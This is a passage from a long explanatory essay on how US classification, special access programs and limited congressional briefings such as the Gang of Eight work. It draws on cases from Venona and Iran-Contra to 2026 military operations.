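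The order sets three levels of classification. Information is Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave." The official who classifies it must be able to identify or describe the damage. Officials may not classify anything to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to save a person or agency from embarrassment.

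The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials to whom they delegate the power can make the original decision to classify information. Agencies reported 1,661 such delegations for fiscal 2024, according to the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from the Information Security Oversight Office, a small unit of the National Archives that supervises the whole classification system. In fiscal 2011 the number was 2,362, then the lowest on record, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012).

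But these officials do only a tiny share of the classifying. Anyone who copies or summarizes a secret, or marks a document according to a classification guide, makes a derivative decision, which requires no special authority. Price (2017), in *National Archives*, reports 39,240 original decisions and 55.2 million derivative ones in fiscal 2016, or about 1,400 derivative for each original. Those figures are old, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Information Security Oversight Office* page lists a memo suspending the collection of such statistics for fiscal 2018.

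The quality of classification guides therefore matters. The Information Security Oversight Office examined nine of them in fiscal 2024 and found faults in all but one. Three either gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much to the user's judgment. An employee who thinks a document shouldn't be secret may challenge its classification and appeal to an interagency panel, but only people who already have access to the document can do this. In a compartmented program, they may be the same people who wanted it kept secret.

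### Who has access

To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. These requirements resemble the ones Groves used in the Manhattan Project, but they now apply to many more people.

About 5.4 million people were eligible for classified access or sensitive posts on October 1, 2022, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015) gives 4.5 million for October 2014, though the two counts may not cover quite the same people.

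Many people who are eligible for access to classified information don't have it. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, puts the number eligible in early fiscal 2026 at roughly 5.5 million, of whom only 2.2 to 2.4 million had access. These numbers seem to cover the Defense Department alone. They come from a chart in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), which leaves out four intelligence agencies and includes people who have left their jobs. All such figures are rough; GAO checked about 300 of the government's clearance statistics and found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete.

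Even at Grimes's lowest leak rate, about 4 in a million each year, 2.3 million people with access would produce around nine leaks a year. Need-to-know rules limit how much each leaker can reveal, but an official with an especially valuable secret still has good reason to want far fewer people to know it.

### What a special access program adds

Special access programs provide that shorter list. A Top Secret clearance isn't enough to get into one. Someone who controls access must also approve each person, and the program can set its own rules on storage, travel or background checks. Intelligence agencies run similar arrangements called controlled access programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022).

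Obama's order lets twelve officials create special access programs: the attorney general, the director of national intelligence (who oversees the intelligence agencies), the secretaries of defense, state, energy and homeland security, and the principal deputy of each. The president can authorize others. Unless a statute requires the program, the official creating it must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that ordinary clearance rules wouldn't protect it. These officials are supposed to keep the number of programs to "an absolute minimum" and review each one every year.

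The Information Security Oversight Office has a right to inspect special access programs, but an agency head can limit access to the office's director and one other employee, or to the director alone for the most sensitive programs. One or two people could check whether a program follows the classification rules, but they couldn't do much to find out whether it is a good idea.

The government admits that an acknowledged program exists, while keeping its details secret. This makes it a shallow secret in Pozen's sense, since a legislator or journalist knows what to ask about. Nobody outside an unacknowledged program is supposed to know that it exists. The Air Force began flying its first stealth attack plane, the F-117, in 1981 but did not acknowledge it until November 1988. A waived program is an unacknowledged one that the secretary of defense has exempted from the normal reports to Congress.

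### What the Pentagon has to tell Congress

Section 119 of Title 10 (Armed Forces) of the U.S. Code, as Congress enacted it in December 1987, required the secretary of defense to send the defense committees a yearly report on every special access program in the budget. The report had to describe each program and its milestones, state its cost to date, and estimate its cost over the next several years. A second yearly report had to justify the special status of new programs and identify existing programs with a similar technology or mission. Identifying similar programs is useful because two secret offices could otherwise spend years building the same thing without finding out.

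In 1990 Congress barred the Pentagon from starting a special access program until 30 days after notifying the defense committees. The Pentagon doesn't need the committees' approval, but they have a month to object, ask questions or threaten the program's funding. Congress had much less opportunity to do this with the atomic bomb.

The secretary can decide, case by case, to keep information out of the reports if including it would harm national security. The secretary must then give that information, and the reasons for the waiver, to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee. The defense committees are each chamber's Armed Services Committee, Appropriations Committee and Appropriations defense subcommittee. These six panels have twelve such posts, and one person sometimes holds two, so at most twelve members of Congress, or about 2%, learn about a waived program this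 way.

Congress extended the waiver to the 30-day notice for nuclear weapons programs, in a parallel law, the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs*, but not for Pentagon programs, so the difference looks deliberate. On a plain reading, the full defense committees should get some notice of even a waived Pentagon program before it starts. But Congress didn't specify what the notice must contain, and a code name and a date might be enough.

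The duty to submit the two yearly reports ended on December 31, 2021, according to a note still in the code in August 2025, but the 30-day rule has no such end date. Congress has also barred the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence from cutting off the defense committees' existing access to classified programs, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119a*, a summary of a neighboring section. The committees can therefore still ask for the same information, though members who already know what to ask about are more likely to get it.

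### Programs reported to four people

The U.S. Code's *Reports relating to certain special access programs and similar programs* covers special access programs at every department and agency except the Pentagon, the nuclear weapons agency and the intelligence agencies, which have their own rules. It requires reports to a fairly wide group in Congress: the party leaders, the committees that authorize and fund the agency, and a general oversight committee in each chamber.

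In March 2022 Congress passed section 3348a of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*. It applies to special access programs and any "similar sensitive program" in parts of the government that the earlier laws don't cover, including programs set up at the president's direction. Every department or agency with a special access program already falls under another law, so the remaining parts are probably bodies such as the White House staff. The Congressional Research Service mentions programs established under the authority of the National Security Council, where the president and senior officials discuss foreign and military policy.

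Reports on these programs go to the Senate majority and minority leaders, the speaker of the House and the House minority leader, but not to committee chairs.

In other respects the rules are tougher than the Pentagon's. The four leaders must hear about a new program 30 days before it starts, nobody may spend money on it until they have had a briefing, and there is no waiver. A president therefore couldn't lawfully hide a program from all of Congress this way. The weakness is that the leaders can do only so much with a briefing. They have great power over which bills reach a vote, but they run whole chambers and usually depend on committees to examine in detail whether a technical program makes sense.

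The same 2022 act gave Congress much broader access to the intelligence agencies' controlled access programs. An agency must now notify committees as well as leaders before it creates one, and the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* requires the director of national intelligence to brief them on each program at least twice a year. A draft from the House of Representatives (2021) would have limited briefings on certain related programs to the chairs and senior minority members of the intelligence committees, plus staff they selected. So Congress could ask for wide reporting in 2022. It may have settled for reporting to only four people in section 3348a because it expected presidents to resist anything more, or because it thought such programs would be rare.

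(Covert action, meaning operations abroad in which the government hides its role, has separate rules that allow some briefings to be limited to eight members.)

### One program at each stage

Suppose the Air Force wants to build a satellite that can quietly disable other satellites. It could protect the plan in several ways:

| Status | Who in Congress can learn of it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
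| Ordinary Top Secret | The defense committees, and usually any member who goes to read the classified part of the defense bill | Question officials in closed hearings, have cleared staff check the costs, ask for an audit, propose a cut |
| Acknowledged special access program | The defense committees get the details, and everyone else can know that it exists | Committee members can do most of the same things with fewer staff, and other members can ask questions |
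| Unacknowledged special access program | The defense committees | Committee members can question and cut it, but can't tell other members what they are voting on |
| Waived program | Holders of twelve posts get the details | Object to the secretary, or try to cut the money without explaining why |
| White House program under section 3348a | Four party leaders | Object to the president, or hold up a spending bill |

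At recent committee sizes, the defense committees together have somewhat fewer than 200 members, so moving a program to special access status excludes more than 300 of the 535 members of Congress from its details. This is less drastic than it sounds, because most of them would never have looked. The members who write the defense budget are still informed and can get help from staff.

The waiver does more damage, although it excludes fewer people. A junior committee member who used to design satellites would be an excellent critic of this program, but the law gives that member no right to the details and doesn't provide for briefing staff. The chair of an appropriations subcommittee can still stop the satellite by quietly striking the money from a draft bill. The senior minority member can't do that without persuading the chair or the secretary. Both the chair and the minority member must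 rely on information from the people who want to build the satellite, much as Rayburn and his colleagues did in 1944.

By May 1945, twelve legislators had also been briefed on the atomic bomb or shown part of it. Today's twelve hear earlier, and the secretary can't leave out a chair who seems likely to object. If they decide that the public must know, they are also safer than an engineer or a machinist would be, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. A member who did this with a waived program could expect punishment from colleagues and probably wouldn't get another briefing.

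### Does this strengthen the president?

Simmel thought a secret raises the standing of whoever holds it, and Weber thought secrecy mostly helps officials against the rulers they serve. American history since 1946 offers some evidence on which of them was right.

In 1943 Army codebreakers began working on telegrams between Moscow and Soviet offices in the United States, in a project later called Venona. By the end of 1946 they could read parts of some messages, which eventually helped expose Klaus Fuchs and many other spies. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a senator who chaired a commission on government secrecy in the 1990s, argued in his 1998 book *Secrecy* that the Army never told President Truman about the project. His main evidence was an FBI memo from October 1949. According to the memo, General Omar Bradley, then the country's senior military officer, had sided with a colleague who wanted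 to keep the project from the White House, and would take personal responsibility for telling the president if the contents made it necessary.

If Moynihan was right, the Army had strong evidence about Soviet espionage while the president, who was entitled to see it, was publicly dismissing some of the spy charges as politics. Moynihan thought this was typical of agencies, which he said treat secrets as property and share them only in exchange for something. He also described secrecy as a form of regulation. Americans can read and argue about most regulations, but they can't see how much secrecy there is or what it covers.

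Historians have been more cautious about Truman. Bradley had promised to tell him if necessary, so he had not ruled it out, and someone could have briefed Truman orally without leaving a record. John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr, who wrote a history of Venona, think Bradley probably did withhold it. But they point out that Truman received much of the substance in FBI and Justice Department reports, without learning that it came from Soviet telegrams.

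This version is more believable than one in which Truman knew nothing, and it still supports much of Moynihan's argument. Truman distrusted J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, and suspected that talk of Soviet spies was exaggerated for political reasons. He had the reports but no good way to judge them, because the people who knew why they were reliable hadn't told him. By 1949 Moscow probably knew more about Venona than Truman did, since it had learned of the project from William Weisband, who worked alongside the codebreakers, and from Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer in Washington.

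Special access programs give officials many more opportunities to do this. In July 2010, *Top Secret America* (Priest and Arkin, 2010), a two-year *Washington Post* investigation, reported that the secret world built after September 11, 2001 had grown so large that nobody knew what it cost or how many programs it contained. The article's best-known line came from James Clapper, then the Pentagon's top intelligence official. He said that "only one entity in the entire universe", God, could see all the special access programs (emptywheel, *WaPo Top Secret Story*, 2010). The day after the article appeared, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence held a hearing on whether he should become director of national intelligence (*Nomination of Lieutenant General James Clapper, Jr*, 2011).

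Clapper was presumably exaggerating. Under Obama's order, which was already in force, the president's national security adviser can ask any agency head for a briefing on all of that agency's special access programs. With six requests, the adviser could in principle cover every agency whose head can create such programs. But six long briefings would give a president something like a list, and probably not enough understanding to notice which program was in trouble.

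In 1990 the Navy was developing a stealth attack plane, the A-12, as a special access program. That April, after reviewing several aircraft programs, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that he would go ahead with it. Weeks later the contractors revealed that the plane would be late and well over its price ceiling. Cheney canceled it in January 1991, so he clearly had effective control once he knew the facts. It is hard to tell how much secrecy delayed the bad news, since managers of unclassified weapons programs also set optimistic schedules.

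So Weber seems closer to the truth about presidents and cabinet secretaries dealing with their own officials. Secrecy does strengthen the president against Congress, because the president can choose a status that leaves only twelve or four members informed. But the rest of Congress then can't bring the president bad news.

### Chevaline

Britain's Chevaline program helps show whether this is peculiar to American law. In the 1970s, the program secretly modified Britain's Polaris submarine missiles so their warheads could get past the missile defenses around Moscow. Conservative and Labour governments both paid for it, and Parliament first heard about it on January 24, 1980, when the defense secretary, Francis Pym, told the House of Commons that it would cost about £1 billion.

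The estimate in the early 1970s had been £175 million. Prices in Britain roughly tripled over the period, so the real cost probably about doubled, which is bad but less so than the raw figures suggest. Parliament had approved the money under broader headings of the defense budget. In 1982 the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the Commons, criticized the ministry for keeping such a large project from Parliament. British law had no equivalent of section 119, and no member of the opposition had a right to be told about the project.

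The secrecy helped prime ministers. Harold Wilson and James Callaghan led a Labour Party in which many members opposed nuclear weapons, and an open debate might have split the government. They confined the important decisions to a few ministers, much as Simmel's English king did with his private circle.

It's less clear that the secrecy gave prime ministers more control over the program. Costs kept rising, and each new group of ministers inherited a project on which their predecessors had already spent a great deal. Denis Healey, Chancellor of the Exchequer from 1974 to 1979, later said he regretted not canceling it. He knew about Chevaline and held one of the most powerful posts in the government, so exclusion doesn't explain why it survived. But no parliamentary committee pressed him to explain what the money was for. Secrecy protected the ministers from their critics and probably made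 it easier for them to put off the hard decision about whether to cancel it.

### The case for keeping lists short

The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes the official aim of classification as reducing the chance that people or foreign governments will obtain information and use it to harm the United States. There is a strong case for this with much technical information. An enemy who learns which radar frequencies can detect a stealth plane may be able to shoot it down. Publishing the design of a compact nuclear weapon would help any government that wanted one, and nobody could take the information back. Even revealing that a program exists can do harm, because a country that hears about a new sensor may start hiding whatever the sensor was meant to find.

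Compartments also limit the damage a spy or leaker can do. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 State Department cables from a network that a very large number of cleared people could use. None of the cables was Top Secret, and the most closely held programs weren't on that network. An analyst with access to everything could have done far more harm.

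But agencies had opened up their networks for a good reason. In 2004 the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks concluded that need-to-know habits had kept agencies from putting together what they separately knew about the hijackers. Shortening an access list lowers the risk of another leak like Manning's, but it may also exclude the one analyst who would have recognized a name. That loss is much harder to see than a leak, because nobody finds out what the analyst would have said, so security officers who are judged on leaks will probably restrict access too much.

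Defenders can also point out that special access programs operate under far more law than the Manhattan Project did. Stimson decided when Congress would hear about the bomb. Today, a secretary of defense who started a special access program without notifying the defense committees would be breaking the law, and even a waiver can't keep the program from the opposition party's senior members. These improvements weaken the common claim that secret programs have no oversight, but they depend on officials to report every program and describe it honestly.

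## Congressional briefings limited to eight members since 1980

A covert action is an operation abroad in which the US government hides its role. The president normally has to report each one to the House and Senate intelligence committees, which together have about 40 members. Since 1980 the president has been able to limit notice of the most sensitive ones to eight members, or 1.5% of Congress. This group, called the Gang of Eight, consists of the four party leaders of the House and Senate and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.

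### From a few chairmen to eight committees

For the CIA's first 27 years, few legislators knew much about its operations. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Legislative Oversight of Intelligence Activities* (1994) describes how the chairs and senior minority members of the defense budget committees, helped by one or two senior staff, dealt with the agency's director. The agency's funding was listed under inconspicuous items in the defense budget, as some of the funding for the atomic bomb had been.

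How much Congress heard depended on the operation. *The Agency and the Hill*, a CIA history by the agency's former inspector general L. Britt Snider, reports that more than 50 senators received information about the agency's long paramilitary campaign in Laos. But Snider found no sign in the agency's records that it told anyone in Congress about its 1970 effort, ordered by President Nixon, to keep Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile.

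In April 1974 the CIA's director, William Colby, told a House subcommittee in closed session about part of the agency's operation in Chile. He told only its chairman about the attempt to arrange a military coup. Michael Harrington, a Massachusetts Democrat, used a House rule to read the transcript, then described it to the press. The uproar helped produce the Hughes-Ryan Amendment that December. It required the president to find that each covert operation was important to national security and to report it "in a timely fashion" to the appropriate committees. The armed services, appropriations and foreign affairs committees of each chamber received these reports, and the two new intelligence committees brought the total to eight by 1977.

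In April 1980, Jimmy Carter sent a military team to rescue American hostages in Tehran without telling any of the eight congressional committees in advance. The mission failed. *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (Rollins and Lange, 2012) describes how angry this made Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee. He said that any member who leaked such a thing "would be hung up by his thumbs." A senior Republican on the same committee defended Carter, saying that lives were put at greater risk with each additional person who was told. Bayh suggested that future presidents could at least tell a group of five or seven members.

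Later that year Congress cut the number of committees to be notified from eight to two and let the president limit advance notice to eight leaders in extraordinary circumstances. This group, known as the Gang of Eight, was created partly to get presidents to inform at least a few members of Congress when they would otherwise have informed none.

### The rule today

The current rule is section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. Before a covert action starts, the president must sign a finding, a written decision that the action supports identifiable foreign policy aims and is important to national security. In an emergency, the written finding can follow within 48 hours. The finding must name the agencies involved and say whether outsiders, such as a foreign government, will take a significant part. It can't authorize anything that violates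 the Constitution or a U.S. statute.

The president alone decides whether to limit notice. The test is whether limiting it is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States," and nobody in Congress has to agree that it is. The president then has three options:

| President's choice | What the eight get | What other intelligence committee members get |
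|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notice | A written report of the finding before the action starts | The same |
| Limited notice | The finding before the action starts, and written reasons for the limit | Word that the eight have received something, and a general description of it |
| No advance notice | Full information "in a timely fashion" afterward, and the reasons for the delay | The same |

Congress added several of these requirements in 2010. Before then, the president didn't have to give written reasons for limiting a notice, and the other committee members might never learn that the notice existed. In Pozen's terms, the 2010 changes turned a deep secret into a shallow one for those members, about 30 people, who can now ask their chair about it. The president must also keep a record of who was told and when, which makes it harder for either side to misremember a briefing.

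The description given to the other members can contain little detail, however, because it must be consistent with the reasons for withholding the rest. After 180 days the president must either give all committee members access or state why the limit is still essential. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* says this statement goes to all committee members, but under the text of the law it goes only to the eight. The president can therefore renew the limit repeatedly without explaining it to the members it excludes.

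A president who briefs only the eight members before a covert action can leave the rest of both intelligence committees uninformed for years, even though a president who tells no one in Congress beforehand must inform both full committees fairly soon. Cumming (2010), in *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, infers that Congress intended the eight-member briefings to provide a short period of extra security around the start of an operation.

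### The Gang of Four

Agencies often brief an even smaller group, the Gang of Four, about sensitive intelligence collection, such as a new way of intercepting messages. Its members are the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. No statute or committee rule provides for these briefings. Rollins and Lange trace them to before the intelligence committees existed, and say that committee leaders have generally accepted them.

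For activities other than covert action, the law requires agencies to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed," a phrase Congress borrowed from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The requirement applies only to the extent consistent with protecting sensitive sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters." Agencies cite this exception to justify briefing only four members. Some critics think the practice is illegal because Congress wrote a procedure for limiting notice of covert actions but not of intelligence collection.

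Shortly before becoming director of national intelligence, James Clapper defended Gang of Eight briefings for "certain rare circumstances." But his predecessor, Dennis Blair, said the Bush administration had wrongly used the procedure for programs that weren't covert actions, including its warrantless surveillance program.

### Notes, staff and colleagues

In 2006 Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, complained to President Bush that members in these briefings couldn't take notes, consult a lawyer or talk to their committee colleagues. Silvestre Reyes, who later chaired the committee, said he couldn't bring lawyers or experts, and that the administration "called the shots." The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) also describes limited notifications as briefings with no notes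 or written record.

Most of these restrictions are custom:

| Restriction | Basis | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The president need only report to the eight | Statute | Congress, with a new law, or the president in a given case |
| Members take no notes | Custom | The committees, by adopting procedures |
| Members bring no staff or lawyers | Custom | The committees, though staff need clearances |
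| Members don't tell committee colleagues | Custom | Probably the members themselves |
| Members don't tell the public | Secrecy law and the rules of each chamber | Congress, though the Constitution already protects what members say in debate |

Rollins and Lange found that arguably no statute stops the leaders from sharing what they hear with the rest of their committees. Bayh did this at least twice in the late 1970s, after consulting Barry Goldwater, the committee's vice chairman. In 1980 Walter Huddleston, the senator managing the bill, said that the eight would decide when to inform the full committees and that the committees would write procedures for doing so. Cumming found no such procedures in the committees' rules. Participants in Congress said that the executive branch had insisted on the procedures that did exist.

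The members have probably accepted these limits because they depend on the agencies for the next briefing. A chair who brought a lawyer or told 20 colleagues would be acting legally, but future briefings might be shorter and come later. According to Cumming, officials often brief the eight members one at a time, sometimes by secure phone, and it isn't clear that the members have ever asked to be briefed together. A member who is briefed alone and leaves without notes can't easily tell if a colleague got a different account.

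### Four ways to push back

The eight members can't veto a covert action. Senator Howard Baker had a clause put into the 1980 law making clear that Congress doesn't have to approve one before it starts.

A member's easiest option is to object in private. Peter Hoekstra, a Republican leader of the House intelligence committee, dismissed colleagues' claims that they were powerless, saying he had once complained to President Bush and got a policy changed. Presidents might listen because, according to Snider's history, they will want to have had Congress on board if an operation ends in disaster or becomes public. Nedal and Schramm (2025), in *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress*, make the related argument that attention from Congress constrains presidents considering covert action.

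An objection from a member of Congress is unlikely to stop a determined president. In 1961 J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, heard rumors of a planned invasion of Cuba and wrote to President Kennedy opposing it. Kennedy invited him to a meeting at the State Department in early April, which gave him an unusually good opportunity to object, in person and before the decision was final. The Bay of Pigs operation still went ahead later that month and collapsed within days.

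Congress also controls funding, but it usually can't withhold it in time to stop an operation from starting. After notifying the committees, the CIA can pay for a new covert action from a reserve fund that Congress has already filled. The agency has to ask Congress to refill the fund each year, so a long operation needs continuing support, but a short one can finish before anyone votes. The eight would also have to persuade their committees to withhold the money, which probably means telling them what it is for.

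A few members have cut off money without a public fight. In 1968 the leaders of two appropriations subcommittees stopped CIA funding for a program in the South Vietnamese countryside but left the Pentagon free to pay for it. In 1975 Congress passed its first law cutting off money for a covert operation, ending American support for two armed groups in Angola.

Legislation can impose a lasting limit, but it needs a majority in each chamber, and most members won't know about a secret operation. The best example is Congress's response to President Reagan's support for the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Just Security's *Will the Intelligence Committees Meet the Challenge of CIA Covert Action*, by the former congressional staff director Stephen Weissman, recounts how newspapers published details of the program and liberal members introduced bills to end it. Edward Boland,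 chairman of the House intelligence committee, then backed a ban on CIA and Pentagon support meant to overthrow the Nicaraguan government. Before the debate on a later bill, he arranged a secret session of the House so that all members could hear the facts.

The first ban allowed aid that officials said had some other purpose. In 1983 and 1984, the CIA mined and attacked Nicaraguan harbors. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, the president's finding had indicated that no Americans would take part, but CIA officers led the attacks. Goldwater, a conservative who by then chaired the Senate committee, publicly denounced the agency's director, William Casey, for withholding information. Later in 1984, Congress banned financial support for the Contras' war. Boland might still have objected without the press coverage, but finding votes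 would have been much harder.

As a last resort, a member can disclose the secret. In 1970 Fulbright reportedly warned the CIA's director that he would "get up on the Senate floor and blow the operation" if he caught him trying to upset the Chilean election. The propaganda campaign went ahead, and after the first round of voting Nixon ordered the agency to do more. Such threats are hard to make believable, because revealing an operation may get people killed.

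Actual disclosure has done more, though slowly. Harrington's leak helped change the law four years after the Chilean election. In 1971 Senator Stuart Symington publicly called the Laos campaign "a secret war," although the CIA had briefed him on it for years and taken him there. The CIA's overseers in Congress then decided the agency should leave Laos, and it ended its operations there after the 1973 peace agreements.

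### Iran-Contra

In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly sold weapons to Iran, hoping to free American hostages held in Lebanon. Officials used some of the profits to support the Contras, whom Congress had refused to fund.

Reagan signed a finding for the missile sales on January 17, 1986. In it, he directed Casey not to report it to Congress, and neither the committees nor the Gang of Eight heard about it. An earlier finding was meant to approve a CIA-assisted shipment after it had taken place, and Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, later admitted tearing up the signed copy.

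In 1984, Casey agreed to tell the Senate committee about important changes in covert operations. In 1986, he and the committee's leaders added a promise of advance notice whenever an ongoing operation would supply significant military equipment for the first time. They reportedly reached this agreement several months after Reagan had signed the Iran finding (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Casey was already withholding the most important case from the senators while they negotiated with him for better notice.

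The eight members couldn't object to the arms sales to Iran until a Lebanese magazine exposed the sales in November 1986. Congress couldn't have stopped the aid to the Contras by refusing to appropriate money, because Iran's payments funded part of it. Within the administration, Secretary of State George Shultz had opposed the sales, but the people running the operation could keep him out of much of it too.

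Congress rewrote the law in 1991, after President George H. W. Bush rejected an earlier version. According to Conner's *Intelligence Oversight*, the new act defined covert action in statute for the first time, required written findings and repealed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment. It also prohibited findings that approve a covert action after the fact. The law now requires a finding before any agency spends money on a covert action, even money that Congress didn't appropriate.

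The 1991 act didn't settle how long a president may wait before telling Congress. The executive branch claimed a constitutional right to withhold notice for as long as the president thought necessary. The legislators who negotiated the act replied that "timely" notice meant notice within a few days. Bush wrote that he expected to meet that limit but would rely on his constitutional powers if he took longer. Robert Gates, his nominee to run the CIA, said he would consider resigning if a delay went beyond a few days. If a future president withheld notice as Reagan did, the law would be clearer, but Congress would still have to learn of the operation some other way.

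### The argument over limited notice

Executive officials argue that leaks about some operations would put lives at risk, and that limited notice lets the president protect those operations while still consulting Congress. In 2009 the Obama administration threatened to veto a bill that would have taken the decision to limit notice away from the president. The administration called the procedure an important and established way to protect the most sensitive intelligence activities. Supporters add that the eight members can go straight to the president, and that the party leaders among them have great influence over spending.

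Carter's example also supports the case for limiting briefings to eight members. If presidents could only tell 40 people or nobody, they would probably choose to tell nobody more often.

How much briefing Congress raises the risk of a leak depends on how many people already know. Suppose 200 officials, soldiers and contractors know about an operation, and each has the 1% yearly chance of leaking assumed earlier. The chance of a leak within a year is about 87%. Telling the Gang of Eight adds about one percentage point, and telling all 40 committee members adds a little over four. If only a dozen people know, telling eight more adds about seven points. The negotiators of the 1991 act seem to have reasoned similarly. They said presidents should limit notice only when as few people as possible should know, and should hold the executive branch to the same standard.

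This calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to leak. A president might dispute that, because an opposition leader has political reasons to leak that a helicopter pilot doesn't. But a critic with different motives might also be more likely to notice what is wrong with the plan.

Committee members complain that presidents have overused limited notice and that briefings contain too little information to judge a program. A full committee can call witnesses and compare this year's account with last year's, which a party leader briefed without staff can't easily do. In 2013, the Congressional Research Service still listed basic facts as unclear, including whether presidents had reserved limited notice for the most sensitive operations and whether the eight members had ever decided to inform the committees. With so little evidence, neither side can show how well the system works.

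I find the committees' case stronger for operations that last months or years, and the executive's stronger for a raid planned for next Tuesday.

### Six alternatives

While Congress was debating the 2010 law, Cumming set out six ways to change the procedure. Opponents in Congress or the administration raised the drawbacks listed for the first two, and the rest are inferences from how the proposals would work.

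| Alternative | Cost |
|---|---|
| Let each intelligence committee decide when to limit access | The president loses control over sensitive information, and a dispute with a committee could end in deadlock |
| Tell all committee members when the president withholds something, and describe its main features | More tension between Congress and the president over access |
| Let each committee's chair and senior minority member decide on the president's request, with access limited if they disagree | One ally of the president can keep the limit in place |
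| Keep the Gang of Eight but allow notes, require written reasons, confine it to covert action and end the limit once the operation is no longer sensitive | More records to protect, and arguments over when the sensitive period has ended |
| Brief only the Gang of Four at first, but let them consult party leaders and staff | Party leaders lose their guaranteed briefing |
| Tell both full committees about every covert action | More chances of a leak, and a stronger temptation to tell nobody beforehand |

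The House intelligence committee chose the first approach and the Senate committee chose the second. The House eventually accepted the Senate's version, which became the basis of the 2010 law. Congress also adopted parts of the fourth, including written reasons and the 180-day review. Allowing notes and joint briefings would be a small next step, since neither would expand the group being briefed.

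### Iran and Venezuela, 2025–2026

Several recent disputes over the Gang of Eight concerned operations outside the covert action law, which excludes "traditional" military and law enforcement activities. In 1991 the law's negotiators described traditional military activities as those a US military commander directs in hostilities where the American role will be apparent or acknowledged. A president's duty to consult Congress about such operations comes mainly from the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which covers sending US forces into hostilities. When presidents brief the eight about these operations, they follow a custom borrowed from intelligence law.

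On June 21, 2025, American forces bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and President Trump announced the strikes that night. Axios' *Jeffries fumes at Trump for blindsiding Congress on Iran strikes* (2025) reported that the Republican leaders of the intelligence committees got advance briefings, but their Democratic counterparts, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, did not. The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, got a cursory call. The White House said it couldn't reach Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, before the strikes, and that it had no obligation to call anyone. When one party controls both chambers, half of the Gang of Eight's guaranteed members come from the minority, so briefing only one party defeats much of the group's purpose, whatever the law required.

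The US carried out both kinds of operation in Venezuela. On October 15, 2025, Trump confirmed that he had authorized CIA covert action there (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Confirms Report He Authorized CIA Action in Venezuela*, 2025). Section 3093 covered that action and apparently also a CIA strike on a Venezuelan dock that became public in December. But the administration did not tell Congress before US forces seized the country's leader, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. It called the seizure a law enforcement operation with military support.

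Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that advance notice would have endangered the mission, because its timing depended on conditions being right. Trump said, "Congress has a tendency to leak" (Michigan Public, 2026). Rubio briefed the Gang of Eight two days after the raid. Presidents have sometimes trusted the group with this kind of secret. The Obama administration briefed it on events leading up to the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden.

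The eight got much more notice before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Rubio briefed them for an hour the Tuesday before, then phoned all eight the night before the strikes and reached seven (Washington Examiner, *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack*, 2026). The armed services committees heard about the attack only after it had begun. This was again an open military operation, and Trump reported it to Congress in a war powers letter on March 2.

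Warner was among those Rubio had notified. He told NOTUS, a political news site, that Congress had so far been "totally" irrelevant "because we've not used our power." Early notice had given him a chance to object, but he still lacked a majority. Because the war was public, other members could use powers they couldn't have used against a secret operation. On June 3, a few House Republicans joined Democrats to pass a resolution to halt military action against Iran, as WTOP News' *House approves war powers resolution to halt military action against Iran* (2026) reported. In July, after a ceasefire broke down, Trump notified Congress that military action had resumed.

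## Warrantless surveillance after September 2001

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect the content and metadata of phone calls and internet messages without court orders. Metadata shows who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. The program's cover name was Stellar Wind. To collect content, the NSA needed probable cause to believe that one party was in Afghanistan or involved in international terrorism. It collected metadata in bulk, including large numbers of records of Americans' calls and emails to each other.

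The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) barred officials from electronic surveillance unless a statute authorized it, which usually meant getting an order from a special court that meets in secret. The NSA thought this was too slow for chasing terrorists. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), data arrived four to six weeks after a normal request. In December 1999, the NSA had proposed tracing contacts through Americans' phone numbers in metadata it already held, but the Justice Department's intelligence office replied that FISA didn't allow it. The White House didn't consult that office in 2001. Officials also dropped early efforts to amend the law, apparently because they feared a public debate would reveal intelligence methods.

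### The access list

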